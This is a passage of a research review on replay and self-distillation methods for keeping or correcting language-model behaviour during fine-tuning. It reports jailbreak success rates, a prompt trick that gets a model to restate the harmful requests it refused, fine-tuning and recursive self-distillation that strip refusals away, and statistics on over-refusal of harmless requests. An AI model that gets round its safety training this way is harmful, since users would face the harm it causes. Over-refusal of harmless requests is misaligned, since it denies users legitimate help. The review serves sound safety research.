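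The held-out tasks resemble the replayed ones. ARC-Challenge contains science questions like some in MMLU, and SVAMP, like GSM8K, consists of arithmetic word problems. *Talking to Yourself* describes a stricter test, in which the self-generated replay excluded every dialogue that GPT-4o labelled as mathematics, logic or code. Llama-3-8B-Instruct still scored 73.7% on school mathematics, against 74.2% with the full replay and 65.6% with none. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 82.3%, against 82.1% and 77.7%. The paper's explanation is that much of the forgetting comes from adapting to an unfamiliar style of text, and that replay in the model's own style counteracts this regardless of the replay's subject.

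Cho and colleagues also let the model choose two of the four tasks to replay before it learned MedQA. When the four-billion-parameter model received a description of the new task and some examples, its choices preserved 95.7% of earlier correct answers on the held-out tasks, compared with 92.9% for random choices. The smaller models showed no such advantage. In a separate trial, a 1.7-billion-parameter model proposed additional tasks. Its accuracy on SVAMP fell from 78% to 20%, partly because it often stopped giving a number that the scoring program could read. Without a comparison run, the trial can't show whether the proposed tasks caused the loss, but it shows that replay doesn't guarantee preservation.

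### Lost and gained answers

A model's average accuracy can stay almost the same while its individual answers change. After Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 256 medical questions, its average accuracy on the four held-out tasks rose by only 0.05 points, but 3.56% of its answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. They therefore also report *retention*, the share of initially correct answers that remain correct after training. The model lost 5.7% of its initially correct answers on the three held-out tasks where it had enough of them to measure retention.

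Replacing 59 of the 256 medical questions with self-generated replay reduced that loss to 3.5%, but it also reduced the gain on medical questions from 1.17 points to 0.49. Some of the protection may therefore have come from training less on the new task. A comparison of safety edits would need to keep the amount of edit data fixed to rule this out.

The idea of counting changes answer by answer comes from Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that learning one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. They also correct for lucky guesses, because two models guessing at random on two-option questions would appear to show 25% of answers lost and 25% gained. Cho and colleagues report uncorrected counts, so some of their changes may come from guessing. The pattern appears in reinforcement learning, which rewards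 a model for correct answers, as well as in fine-tuning on examples. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tracked a Qwen model during reinforcement learning and found that accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, while the number of problems the model had once solved but now got wrong kept rising.

Researchers could track a disposition in the same way. If a model flatters users on 10% of test prompts both before and after an edit, the edit may have changed nothing, or it may have removed flattery from some prompts and introduced it on others. Researchers would need a prompt-by-prompt record to distinguish these outcomes, and only the first would suggest that replay had preserved the disposition.

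### From abilities to dispositions

Neither Marek and colleagues nor Cho and colleagues measured a disposition, though Cho and colleagues warn that replay can reproduce a model's errors. If replay's protection spreads to dispositions, it would most plausibly spread to those the new training didn't target. For example, a developer who used broad replay while removing political censorship might leave a habit of flattery intact, even if the replay contained no flattery.

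The case is weaker for the disposition that the edit targets. Nothing in the stance-classification data contradicted the model's knowledge of science, so replay only had to prevent accidental damage. In contrast, edit data would push directly against the unwanted behaviour. Replay might still limit how far the edit's effects spread to other prompts.

One small experiment measured whether protecting old answers interferes with correcting old mistakes. *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (Cho, Chunara and Cha, 2026) introduces CPLUS, which never trains on the replay examples. It shrinks the proposed update to a weight if it estimates that the update would make the model worse on a set of reference examples. A wrong reference answer can therefore slow a correction but can't pull the model back towards the mistake.

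They used CPLUS to train Qwen3-0.6B on medical questions, with eight commonsense questions and their correct answers among the references. When the original model had already got those eight questions right, the trained model kept 83.5% of its correct answers on other commonsense questions and corrected 13.4% of its wrong ones. When the original model had got them wrong, the trained model kept 80.9% and corrected 23.5%. These figures come from a single run and concern factual mistakes. The results suggest that a developer could make a protected model easier to correct by including some of its known failures with the right answers among the references, though it would retain slightly less.

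## Replaying a model's own safe and unsafe answers

Fine-tuning often makes a model less safe, even when the new data are harmless. When Fang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on school mathematics problems, its rate of harmful answers to one set of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get round a model's safety training) rose from 10.50% to 22.88%. Self-generated replay might prevent this by rehearsing the model's refusals. But a model that refuses most dangerous requests usually answers some of them, so its replay may rehearse harmful answers too. Unlike the experiments on science and arithmetic, experiments on safety replay measure this unwanted behaviour directly.

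### Safety questions written by the model

Fang and colleagues call their method GR-SAP. It has five steps:

1. Tell the model that it refused a request because of concerns about a topic such as theft or privacy, and ask it to repeat the request. Start its reply with "Sure, the specific request is" and an opening quotation mark, so that it carries on by writing a request. Do this 512 times for each of 38 topics.
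2. Discard requests that are unusually predictable or unpredictable, nearly identical to others, or off the topic.
3. Give the model each remaining request as if a user had sent it, and record the answer.
4. Check the answers with WildGuard, a separate safety classifier. If an answer is unsafe, repeat the request with a note that it is harmful and an instruction to refuse, and record the new answer instead.
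5. Mix the results into the new training data, so that they make up 10% of it.

The paper doesn't name the model that writes the replacement answers in step 4, but it describes the data as self-synthesized, so the model presumably writes them itself. Unsafe answers usually make up less than 10% of the set. Fang and colleagues thought these cases especially valuable, so they drew up to half of the replay examples from them. A run on mathematics used 7,168 examples. About 717 of these were replay examples, including up to 358 rewritten refusals.

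The table gives the percentage of answers that WildGuard judged harmful, averaged over four sets of test questions and, for the fine-tuned models, over five new tasks. The last two columns split GR-SAP's benefit into the reduction down to the model's original rate, which is preservation, and any further reduction below that rate, which is not.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, no replay | Fine-tuned, GR-SAP | Increase prevented (points) | Further reduction (points) |
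|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 | 3.73 | 6.28 | 0.58 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.39 | 16.41 | 10.70 | 4.02 | 1.69 |
| Mistral | 37.25 | 45.54 | 13.68 | 8.29 | 23.57 |

Mistral had the most room for improvement, and about three quarters of its gain came from correcting its existing behaviour. A method that only preserved that behaviour would have left it giving harmful answers 37% of the time.

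OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models whose developers published its training data, so Fang and colleagues could also replay its original safety examples. The rate was 0.60% with those examples and 0.50% with GR-SAP. Self-generated replay did at least as well as the original data here, though OLMo 2 was so safe to begin with that neither could make much difference.

### Unsafe answers kept, dropped or rewritten

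Besides rewriting the unsafe answers in the replay, Fang and colleagues tried keeping them and dropping them. Llama 3 gave harmful answers 5.99% of the time when they kept the unsafe answers, 4.99% when they dropped them and 0.58% when they rewrote them. For OLMo 2, the figures were 0.57%, 0.55% and 0.50%.

Replay that included the unsafe answers kept OLMo 2 close to its original rate of 0.60%, as a faithful copy of its old behaviour should. It barely helped Llama 3, which ended far above its original 3.73%. Llama 3's final rate was only slightly below the 6.28% it reached without replay, and that difference is well within the variation between runs. So the Llama 3 result isn't evidence that replay preserved harmful compliance, because this replay hardly preserved the model's refusals either. The result also means that nearly all of GR-SAP's benefit for Llama 3 came from the rewriting.

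In the worked example's terms, a rewritten refusal is edit data with an unwanted rate t of zero, even though the model wrote it. Dropping an unsafe answer removes its prompt from training, so nothing pushes the model in either direction on that prompt. The remaining prompts are mostly ones the model already handled well.

The comparison is confounded because rewriting also let Fang and colleagues fill up to half of the replay with difficult cases. They didn't test whether adding the same number of refusals to easier requests would have helped. They also used WildGuard both to choose which answers to rewrite and to score the final models, so some of the gain may come from learning what WildGuard accepts. Mistral's original rate was 37.25% under WildGuard but 23.60% under a second classifier, Llama Guard 3.

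They also did not measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. One of their examples of harmful compliance is Llama 3 agreeing to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. Many people would consider that request reasonable. A model trained on hundreds of refusals of this kind might score better on safety but be less useful to novelists.

When Fang and colleagues raised the share of replay from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's harmful answers to jailbreak prompts after mathematics training rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. They suggest that the additional data introduces noise and blurs the model's safety boundaries. Another possibility is that the rewritten answers ran out. At 30%, half of the replay would be about 1,075 examples. Less than a tenth of at most 19,456 requests needed rewriting, which leaves fewer than 1,946 rewritten answers to draw on. If they did run out,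 the rest of the replay would have been Llama 3's ordinary answers, which had helped little in the earlier comparison.

### How close the replay comes to the original data

Fang and colleagues support their method with a theorem about how well the model's own data can stand in for its original safety data. Let C be the original data, with requests distributed as D and answers to a request x as μ(·|x). Let C′ be the synthetic data, with requests distributed as D′ and answers from the frozen copy π. Then

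KL(C‖C′) = KL(D‖D′) + E[KL(μ(·|x)‖π(·|x))],

where E is an average over the original requests. The first term measures how far the synthetic requests differ from the original ones, and the second how far the model's answers differ from those its developers wanted. Fang and colleagues argue that the second term is negligible because safety training was meant to minimise it. That is hard to accept for Mistral, which answered 37% of the test questions harmfully, unless its developers' data also contained many harmful answers.

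To check the first term, they used MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. For OLMo 2, the synthetic requests scored 0.455 against the original data and the synthetic answers scored 0.646. Three public safety datasets averaged 0.293 for requests and 0.244 for answers. The synthetic data are the closest substitute they tried, but a score of 0.455 doesn't establish that the difference is small.

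The theorem also applies only to the model's original answers. Rewriting deliberately moves them away from π, so the theorem can't explain why rewriting helped Llama 3 more than any other step.

### Supplied answers and old logits

In GR-SAP, preservation and correction happen in the same training run. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) separated them by training on the same replay examples in two ways. One method trained the model on safe answers from a public dataset. The other trained it to match the frozen copy's *logits*, the raw scores a model computes for every possible next token before converting them to probabilities.

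Logit matching of this kind comes from work on image classifiers. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) introduced Dark Experience Replay in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*. The method stores old images with the network's logits for them, and trains the network to keep producing similar logits as it learns new classes. A second version also trains on the correct labels, to counteract any heavy bias that earlier training may have left in the stored logits.

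Ruellan and Benavides-Prado minimise

L = CE(task) + β · CE(replay) + α · MSE(replay).

CE is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the new model's logits and the frozen copy's. Setting β to 1 turns on training on the supplied answers, and setting α to 1 turns on logit matching. Combining the two settings gives four ways to train.

The replay set held 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless but dangerous-looking requests with helpful answers. All the answers came from the public dataset WildJailbreak, and only the logits came from the frozen copy. This is therefore not strictly self-generated replay and is closer to Marek and colleagues' experiment with borrowed text. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also kept only harmful requests that the frozen copy already refused and harmless ones that it already answered.

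They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on Python code, summaries of German news and science questions, one after another. The table gives percentages averaged over three orders of these tasks. Attack success is the share of 240 harmful requests that the model answered harmfully. The other columns show how often it refused harmless requests in XSTest and OR-Bench-hard, a more difficult set.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Refused, XSTest | Refused, OR-Bench-hard |
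|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None (original model) | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| | New tasks only | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| | With supplied answers | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
| | With logit matching | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| | With both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama | None (original model) | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| | New tasks only | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| | With supplied answers | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| | With logit matching | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
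| | With both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

Supplied answers cut Mistral's attack success rate by 51.1 points from the original, but raised its refusal rate on OR-Bench-hard by 53.4 points. Logit matching changed these rates by only 5.4 and 5.1 points. It prevented most of the harm from fine-tuning, but Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests.

The Llama results come closer to testing whether an anchor to the old model preserves an unwanted disposition. The original Llama was fairly safe but refused 72.4% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-hard. Training on the new tasks alone reduced that to 11.1%. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added logit matching to the same training, the rate was 74.9%, so matching the frozen copy's logits preserved a fault that the training would otherwise have mostly removed. However, the new tasks were not a safety edit. Training on them alone weakened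 refusal in general, and attack success rose to 38.3% as over-refusal fell. If an edit had targeted only over-refusal, with examples of helpful answers to such requests, more of its effect might have survived logit matching.

After selection, the replay set contained no harmless requests that Llama had refused and no harmful requests that Mistral had answered. Both faults persisted after logit matching. So choosing only examples of good behaviour doesn't keep a frozen copy's faults out of the trained model, at least when the training targets are the frozen copy's logits. One likely reason is that the set included several hundred refusals, and whatever leads Llama to refuse a harmful request also leads it to refuse harmless ones that look similar.

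Using both losses shows how much anchoring to the old model interferes with a correction. Adding logit matching to the supplied answers raised Mistral's attack success from 1.0% to 7.1%, undoing about an eighth of the improvement, but the model also refused fewer harmless requests. The two losses didn't conflict much because the frozen copy already gave the right kind of answer to every request in the replay. If the replay had included requests that the frozen copy answered harmfully, matching its logits would have worked directly against the supplied refusals, and attack success would probably have risen more.

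The squared error could make such a conflict worse than the earlier replay losses would. In the two-answer example, the pull back under forward KL cannot exceed 0.40. Under squared error, the pull is proportional to the gap in log-odds, which is about 4.2 once an edit has cut the unwanted answer from 40% to 1% and keeps growing as that answer gets rarer. The strength of the pull in practice depends on α and on the averaging over tens of thousands of tokens.

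Results were similar across three random seeds, and in a single run on Gemma-2-9B, supplied answers again changed the model's refusals more than logit matching did. Scores on the new tasks hardly differed between the methods, so a developer who checked only those scores and attack success would have missed the rise in over-refusal. Changing the replay set to half harmful and half harmless requests reduced Mistral's refusals on OR-Bench-hard by 11 to 15 points but raised attack success by 1 to 6 points.

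### The refusal direction

Some researchers try to judge whether fine-tuning has damaged a model's safety by looking at its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in these activations controlled refusal in 13 open models. Removing it made the models almost stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse. Later researchers have disputed whether one direction is enough to describe refusal.

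Ruellan and Benavides-Prado estimated this direction by taking the difference between a model's average activations on 112 harmful prompts and on 112 harmless ones. They then compared the directions from before and after training using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same. On Mistral, the similarity was 0.976 after logit matching, 0.737 after training on the new tasks alone and 0.718 with supplied answers. The direction changed by about the same amount in the last two models, but one answered 69.6% of harmful requests and the other 1.0%. The logit-matched model, whose direction changed least, still answered 46.7%.

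They also removed each trained model's own refusal direction and counted how many refusals disappeared. In Llama, this eliminated 71% of refusals after logit matching, close to the original model's 69%, but only 6% after training on supplied answers. Logit matching seems to have left the original refusal mechanism largely intact, whereas training on supplied answers produced refusals that barely depended on the extracted direction. The test used 60 prompts and one layer, so another direction or layer might account for the remaining refusals. A preserved refusal direction is evidence that the model still separates requests to refuse from requests to answer as it did before training, including the cases it got wrong.

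### New data that contradict the old model

The new tasks in these experiments had nothing to do with safety, so the training was not designed to counter the frozen copy's influence. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested a direct conflict, but with the roles reversed, using a safe frozen copy and harmful new data.

The researchers first trained Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 mathematics examples. Without replay, this raised attack success to 66.0%. With Dark Experience Replay on 250 safety examples, it was 0.5%. They then replaced some of the mathematics with harmful requests and harmful answers. When these made up 30% of the data, or about 1,500 examples, attack success was 84.8% without replay and 4.8% with it, so the 250 stored examples largely preserved the model's disposition to refuse.

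If the replay and the harmful data had covered the same prompts with equal weight, the formula in the worked example would predict refusals only about 14% of the time, far below the actual rate. The formula isn't a strict test here, because the prompts differed and the squared error on logits may have had more weight than its share of the examples. Still, the result suggests that a small replay set can dominate much more contradictory data.

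Replaying answers from a frozen copy that complied with harmful requests might preserve compliance through safety fine-tuning as strongly as Alssum and colleagues' replay preserved refusal, provided that it trained compliance as directly as theirs trained refusal. Replay on general subjects would probably preserve compliance much less. Alssum and colleagues also tried matching the model's internal states to those of a frozen copy on the user's own data, with no stored safety examples. This kept attack success to 2.7% when a tenth of the data were harmful, but it rose to 55.6% when a fifth were.

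Even when the teacher was safe, preserving its behavior made the model refuse more often when it shouldn't have. When a tenth of the data was harmful, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests after Dark Experience Replay, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Where a correction can come from

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results are consistent with the idea that imitating the frozen copy keeps a model close to its old behaviour, including its faults, and that correcting those faults requires outside targets. Those targets don't have to be text from another source, though. In GR-SAP, the model itself apparently wrote the replacement answers after being instructed to refuse.

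In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly on reasoning models. Their safety average combines three rates of harmful answers with the rate of over-refusal, so lower is better. For Qwen3-8B, it was 19.6% before training. They trained the model in two ways, and in both a frozen copy of it wrote all the training text. Training on answers that a separate classifier had approved gave an average of 21.3%. When they told the frozen copy that the harmful prompts were harmful and that it should refuse them, then filtered its answers and trained on those, the average fell to 4.5%.

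The first method may have failed more because of its choice of prompts than because the instruction was missing. Lee and colleagues drew five answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if the classifier approved all five. A prompt that the model answers safely 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing, but one that it answers safely 60% of the time has an 8% chance. The method therefore discarded most of the prompts where the model needed correcting, much as Fang and colleagues did when they dropped unsafe answers. Sampling each difficult prompt until a safe answer appeared would show whether a classifier alone is enough.

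Their theory suggests that it could be. Let A be the share of the frozen copy's answers to a prompt that the classifier accepts, and π⁺ the distribution of those accepted answers. For any distribution r that contains only acceptable answers,

KL(r‖π) = −log A + KL(r‖π⁺).

The second term is zero when r equals π⁺, so the safe target closest to the old model is the old model's own output with the unsafe answers removed. The other term, −log A, is unavoidable. It is about 0.5 when the model answers safely 60% of the time and 4.6 when it does so 1% of the time. By this measure, the more common a fault is, the further a developer has to move the model to fix it.

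Replaying text from outside the model may not correct unsafe behavior either. When Fang and colleagues replaced their synthetic examples with ones from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, after removing every answer labelled unsafe, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers rose to 31.60%, about five times the rate without any replay. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports a similar result with answers from OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini only 3.1% of the time, but its minor lapses led to notable failures in the models trained on its answers.

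The successful corrections all use information about which answers are wrong, whether from a classifier, an instruction or a set of well-chosen examples. This information has to cover harmless requests as well. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write refusals to requests for political persuasion and trained it on them. Although the refusals were the model's own, the training changed it drastically. Harmful answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but refusals of harmless requests in XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

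The frozen copy helped limit this damage. In a separate comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues added harmless requests to the training and trained the model to match the frozen copy's probabilities on the answers. Over-refusal was 15.2% when another model had written those answers and 5.2% when Qwen3-8B had written them. They also added pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. On new pairs, refusals of the harmless requests fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%.

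Lee and colleagues found a similar benefit in Qwen3-0.6B. Training the model to match its frozen copy's full probabilities on harmless prompts and to refuse harmful ones improved the safety average from 29.65% to 26.4% (lower is safer) and raised reasoning scores by 1.5 points. Preserving a model's old behaviour need not obstruct a correction if the two apply to different prompts. A student can even learn refusal from a teacher that refuses far too much. In *SafeSteer* (2026), a teacher steered towards refusal rejected nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the students trained with it showed no over-refusal on the same instructions.

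Separating prompts this way works for dangerous requests because a classifier can usually distinguish them from harmless ones. Flattery is harder to isolate because a model may flatter a user who asks about an essay, a business plan or a proof, and a developer would replay those same prompts to preserve the model's ability to write, give advice and do mathematics.

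## Self-distillation from a prompted copy of the same model

In self-distillation from a prompted copy, the teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher has extra context, such as an instruction, a worked example, a document or a user's comments. Lee and colleagues used this method to train Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests. The teacher generated the training answers with an instruction to refuse in its prompt. The student was given only the requests and learned to answer as if its prompt also contained the instruction.

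A developer can prompt a frozen copy of the model to answer differently and use it as the teacher, instead of finding another one. To remove flattery, for example, the developer could tell the teacher not to flatter. Suppose the model flatters users in 40% of its answers and the instruction reduces this to 10%. A student that matched the teacher perfectly would still flatter users in 10% of its answers, and it would also copy every other habit that the instruction left unchanged.

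### The two losses

Either the student or the teacher can write the training text. Let x be a prompt, c the extra context, θ the student and θ̄ the teacher. For an answer y, let hₜ be the part that comes before token t. In *on-policy* self-distillation, the student writes y from x alone. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, give the loss as

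L_on = E[Σₜ KL(θ(·|x, hₜ) ‖ θ̄(·|x, c, hₜ))].

In *off-policy* self-distillation, the teacher writes y with c in its prompt, and the loss is

L_off = E[Σₜ KL(θ̄(·|x, c, hₜ) ‖ θ(·|x, hₜ))].

E is an average over prompts and answers. Both losses are forms of logit distillation. Training updates only the student's weights, because otherwise the teacher could reduce the loss by learning to ignore c.

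The first loss uses reverse KL and the second forward KL, but a developer can choose the direction and the source of the text independently. The developer also chooses how the teacher changes during training. A common rule is to update it after each step by

θ̄ ← (1 − α)θ̄ + αθ.

If α is 0, the teacher is a frozen copy. If α is 1, it always has the student's latest weights. For values in between, its weights follow the student's with a delay.

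### New skills from demonstrations

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani et al., 2026) introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which uses demonstrations as the extra context. The teacher's prompt contains a question, a demonstration of how to answer it, and an instruction to write a new answer with its reasoning. The student answers the question without the demonstration, and training moves its prediction at each token towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights follow the student's slowly, with α between 0.01 and 0.05.

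The demonstrations made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a much better teacher without changing it greatly. On a task of choosing the right software call, the model solved 42% of the examples without demonstrations and 100% with them. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained the model on chemistry questions, tool use and clinical reasoning in separate runs. They compared SDFT with ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations, with that fine-tuning followed by Thinking Machines Lab's recovery step, and with DFT, which reweights the demonstrations to imitate on-policy training. The table gives accuracy on each new task and the average score on six older benchmarks, in percent.

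| Training | Chemistry | Old tasks | Tool use | Old tasks | Medicine | Old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then recovery | 66.0 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 35.6 | 62.6 |
| DFT | 54.8 | 60.2 | 64.2 | 60.8 | 36.2 | 64.0 |
| SDFT | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

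Models trained with SDFT learned the most on every task and lost at most one point on average across the old benchmarks. Their instruction-following score dropped more, from 74.3% to 66.8% after the chemistry training, though ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 35.3%. When Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model all three tasks in turn, SDFT also preserved each new skill while the model learned the next.

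The benchmarks cover knowledge, common sense, coding and following instructions. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true answers over popular misconceptions, comes closest to measuring a disposition. After chemistry training, the TruthfulQA score fell from 47.9% to 36.8% with ordinary fine-tuning but only to 46.5% with SDFT. None of the benchmarks measures flattery or the refusal of harmful requests.

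One further experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues does track a habit, the long reasoning that Olmo-3-7B-Think writes before it answers. They trained the model on medical answers that contained no reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning shortened its responses from an average of 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With SDFT, the responses averaged 4,180 tokens and accuracy rose to 43.7%. The model learned from the demonstrations and mostly kept its habit of long reasoning. An unwanted habit might survive in the same way. If the demonstrations contained no flattery, a teacher that tended to flatter could still do so in its own answers. But the teacher's prompt asked for reasoning, which probably helped to preserve the reasoning habit.

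SDFT was less successful at changing a model's general way of answering. Shenfeld and colleagues found it difficult to turn a model that didn't reason before answering into one that did. SDFT also needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. On the chemistry task, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better at 7 billion parameters and seven points better at 14 billion.

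Students also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text...", which made sense only for the teacher because the students were given no text. Leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss largely stopped this.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The case for training on a model's own answers comes partly from reinforcement learning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, using either ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with a reward based only on whether the answer was correct. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between accuracy on the new task and scores on older benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left the older scores nearly unchanged, whereas ordinary fine-tuning reached the same accuracy on the new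 task only by losing older abilities.

The reinforcement learning loss is

L_RL = −E[g(x, y) log θ(y|x)],

where the model itself generates y, and g is positive if y earned more reward than other answers to the same prompt and negative if it earned less. Ordinary fine-tuning has the same form, but with g fixed at 1 and y taken from a dataset. Reinforcement learning can therefore only reweight answers that the model already gives, which tends to lead it to a solution near the old model. A dataset can pull the model towards answers it would hardly ever have given.

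*RL's Razor* proposes that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task. It tested this by training a small network to recognise clothing and to label images of even digits with any even digit and images of odd digits with any odd digit. The network was then trained further on the digits alone. A curve based only on the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, and for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the paper's language models.

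They also worked out which fully correct set of digit labels was closest to the old network's predictions. Ordinary fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore came from the distribution the network learned, which this method happens to keep close to the old network's.

A solution close to the old model can also keep its faults. Suppose a model flatters the user in 40% of its correct answers and the reward checks only correctness. Lee and colleagues' identity implies that the solution closest to the old model will answer correctly every time and still flatter 40% of the time. To remove the flattery, a developer would have to make the reward depend on it.

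Distance from the old model may not fully explain how much performance a model retains. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes two small training runs in which the models' outputs drifted almost equally far (0.01093 and 0.01092 on a different measure of distance). One model retained 83% of its earlier performance. The other, which had learned on-policy from the first, retained 95%.

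### Retaining more or learning less

Retention scores mean little without scores on the new task, because a model can keep its old abilities by learning nothing new. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) used SDFT to teach three models recent news they couldn't have known. SDFT preserved older abilities best, but the models answered only 5.75% to 10.25% of the news questions correctly, against 35.5% to 48.25% after ordinary fine-tuning. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on tool use with SDFT left its average on older benchmarks unchanged at 65.98% but lowered its tool-use accuracy from 52.57% to 35.05%.

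Zhu and colleagues suggest that a student with no knowledge of the news writes wrong answers, and that even a well-informed teacher gives poor guidance on them. Yet Shenfeld and colleagues had used SDFT to teach a model about natural disasters in 2025, and it answered 89% of the questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. Their teacher saw both the source article and the answer. Zhu and colleagues showed their teacher only the answer, which Shenfeld and colleagues had found to be the least useful context. Zhu and colleagues also used the same learning rate for each method, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues tuned each one separately.

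In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on the news lowered general knowledge scores by only 0.6 to 4.1 points, but it lowered TruthfulQA scores by 16 to 22. Their own method, which has the teacher score the correct answers without either model generating text, produced similar losses. The TruthfulQA drop may come from a change in answering style, but a developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed it.

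Learning rates complicate comparisons between methods. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (2026), the learning rate affected forgetting more than the source of the text did. At equal learning rates on an arithmetic puzzle, off-policy distillation caused less forgetting than on-policy distillation in nearly every comparison. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues for tuning each method for both learning and retention. Shenfeld and colleagues tuned SDFT and the methods they compared it with only for new-task performance, so ordinary fine-tuning might have caused less forgetting with settings that slightly reduced new-task accuracy.

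In *OPDArena* (2026), students trained on their own text generally lost more of their other abilities when the teacher was a fine-tuned version of the model than when it was a version trained by reinforcement learning. A student that trains on its own text can therefore still lose abilities that its teacher has lost.

Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, varied the source of the text, the teacher's update rate and the direction of the KL divergence in 1,200 training runs. In two of their five tasks, arithmetic in base 9 and a compass turned by 90 degrees, the right answers contradicted what the model already knew. Unlike Ans and Rousset, they didn't tell the student which convention applied, so these tasks resemble a safety edit.

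On the contradictory tasks, training on the teacher's text raised accuracy by a median of 8 points more than training on the student's text, with almost no effect on general benchmarks. On the other tasks, the source of the text made little difference. Zuin and colleagues explain that the student's answers stay close to its old behaviour, while the teacher's reach the points where the new behaviour is needed. An on-policy safety edit could have the same difficulty if the model nearly always gives the unwanted answer.

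A frozen teacher also limited learning. On base-9 arithmetic, letting the teacher follow the student at the best rate added 42.0 points to Qwen's accuracy and lowered its score on general benchmarks by 0.6 points. The frozen teacher probably did worse because it still leaned towards base 10 even with the solution in its prompt. However, a moving teacher also helped greatly on one task that didn't contradict the model's knowledge. At the fastest rate tested, an α of 0.25, Qwen ended at or below its original accuracy on every task.

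Ordinary fine-tuning still produced the most learning on most tasks, but it reduced retention by 3 to 21 points. Most versions of self-distillation retained more than fine-tuning did at the same level of learning. SDFT's advantage in these experiments was therefore a better trade-off between learning and retention, rather than higher scores on both.

Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, offer a theory of this trade-off. They represent reasoning as a walk through a network of possible steps. The teacher's hints identify a few difficult steps, and self-distillation changes the student's choices only at those steps, while ordinary fine-tuning changes them at every step of a demonstration. With self-distillation, the student can therefore learn a new task without forgetting old ones, but it keeps the original model's errors at other steps. Ordinary fine-tuning can correct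 those errors, but it may overwrite what the model learned for earlier tasks. The proofs assume that tasks never conflict at the difficult steps, so they don't cover an edit that reverses the model's choice at one of them.

With a moving teacher, many small changes can also add up to a large one. *iSDFT* (Khamis, Ji and colleagues, 2026) limits how far each update can pull the student and adds a KL penalty for moving away from a frozen copy. With this method, 73% of scores on older benchmarks stayed within half a point of the original, compared with 52% for the best alternative.

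### Losing refusals to a harmless cue

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested what happens to safety when the teacher always has the student's latest weights, which they call *recursive self-distillation*. They began with 20 harmful prompts that Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B either refused or answered safely. They then trained each model to behave without a short fixed cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", as it would with the cue, generating a fresh answer for every update.

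The models gradually lost their tendency to refuse. The table shows how often they complied with 440 other harmful requests from SORRY-Bench after training with "Excellent" and text written by the teacher.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 26% | 94% |
| Qwen3 14B | 31% | 97% |

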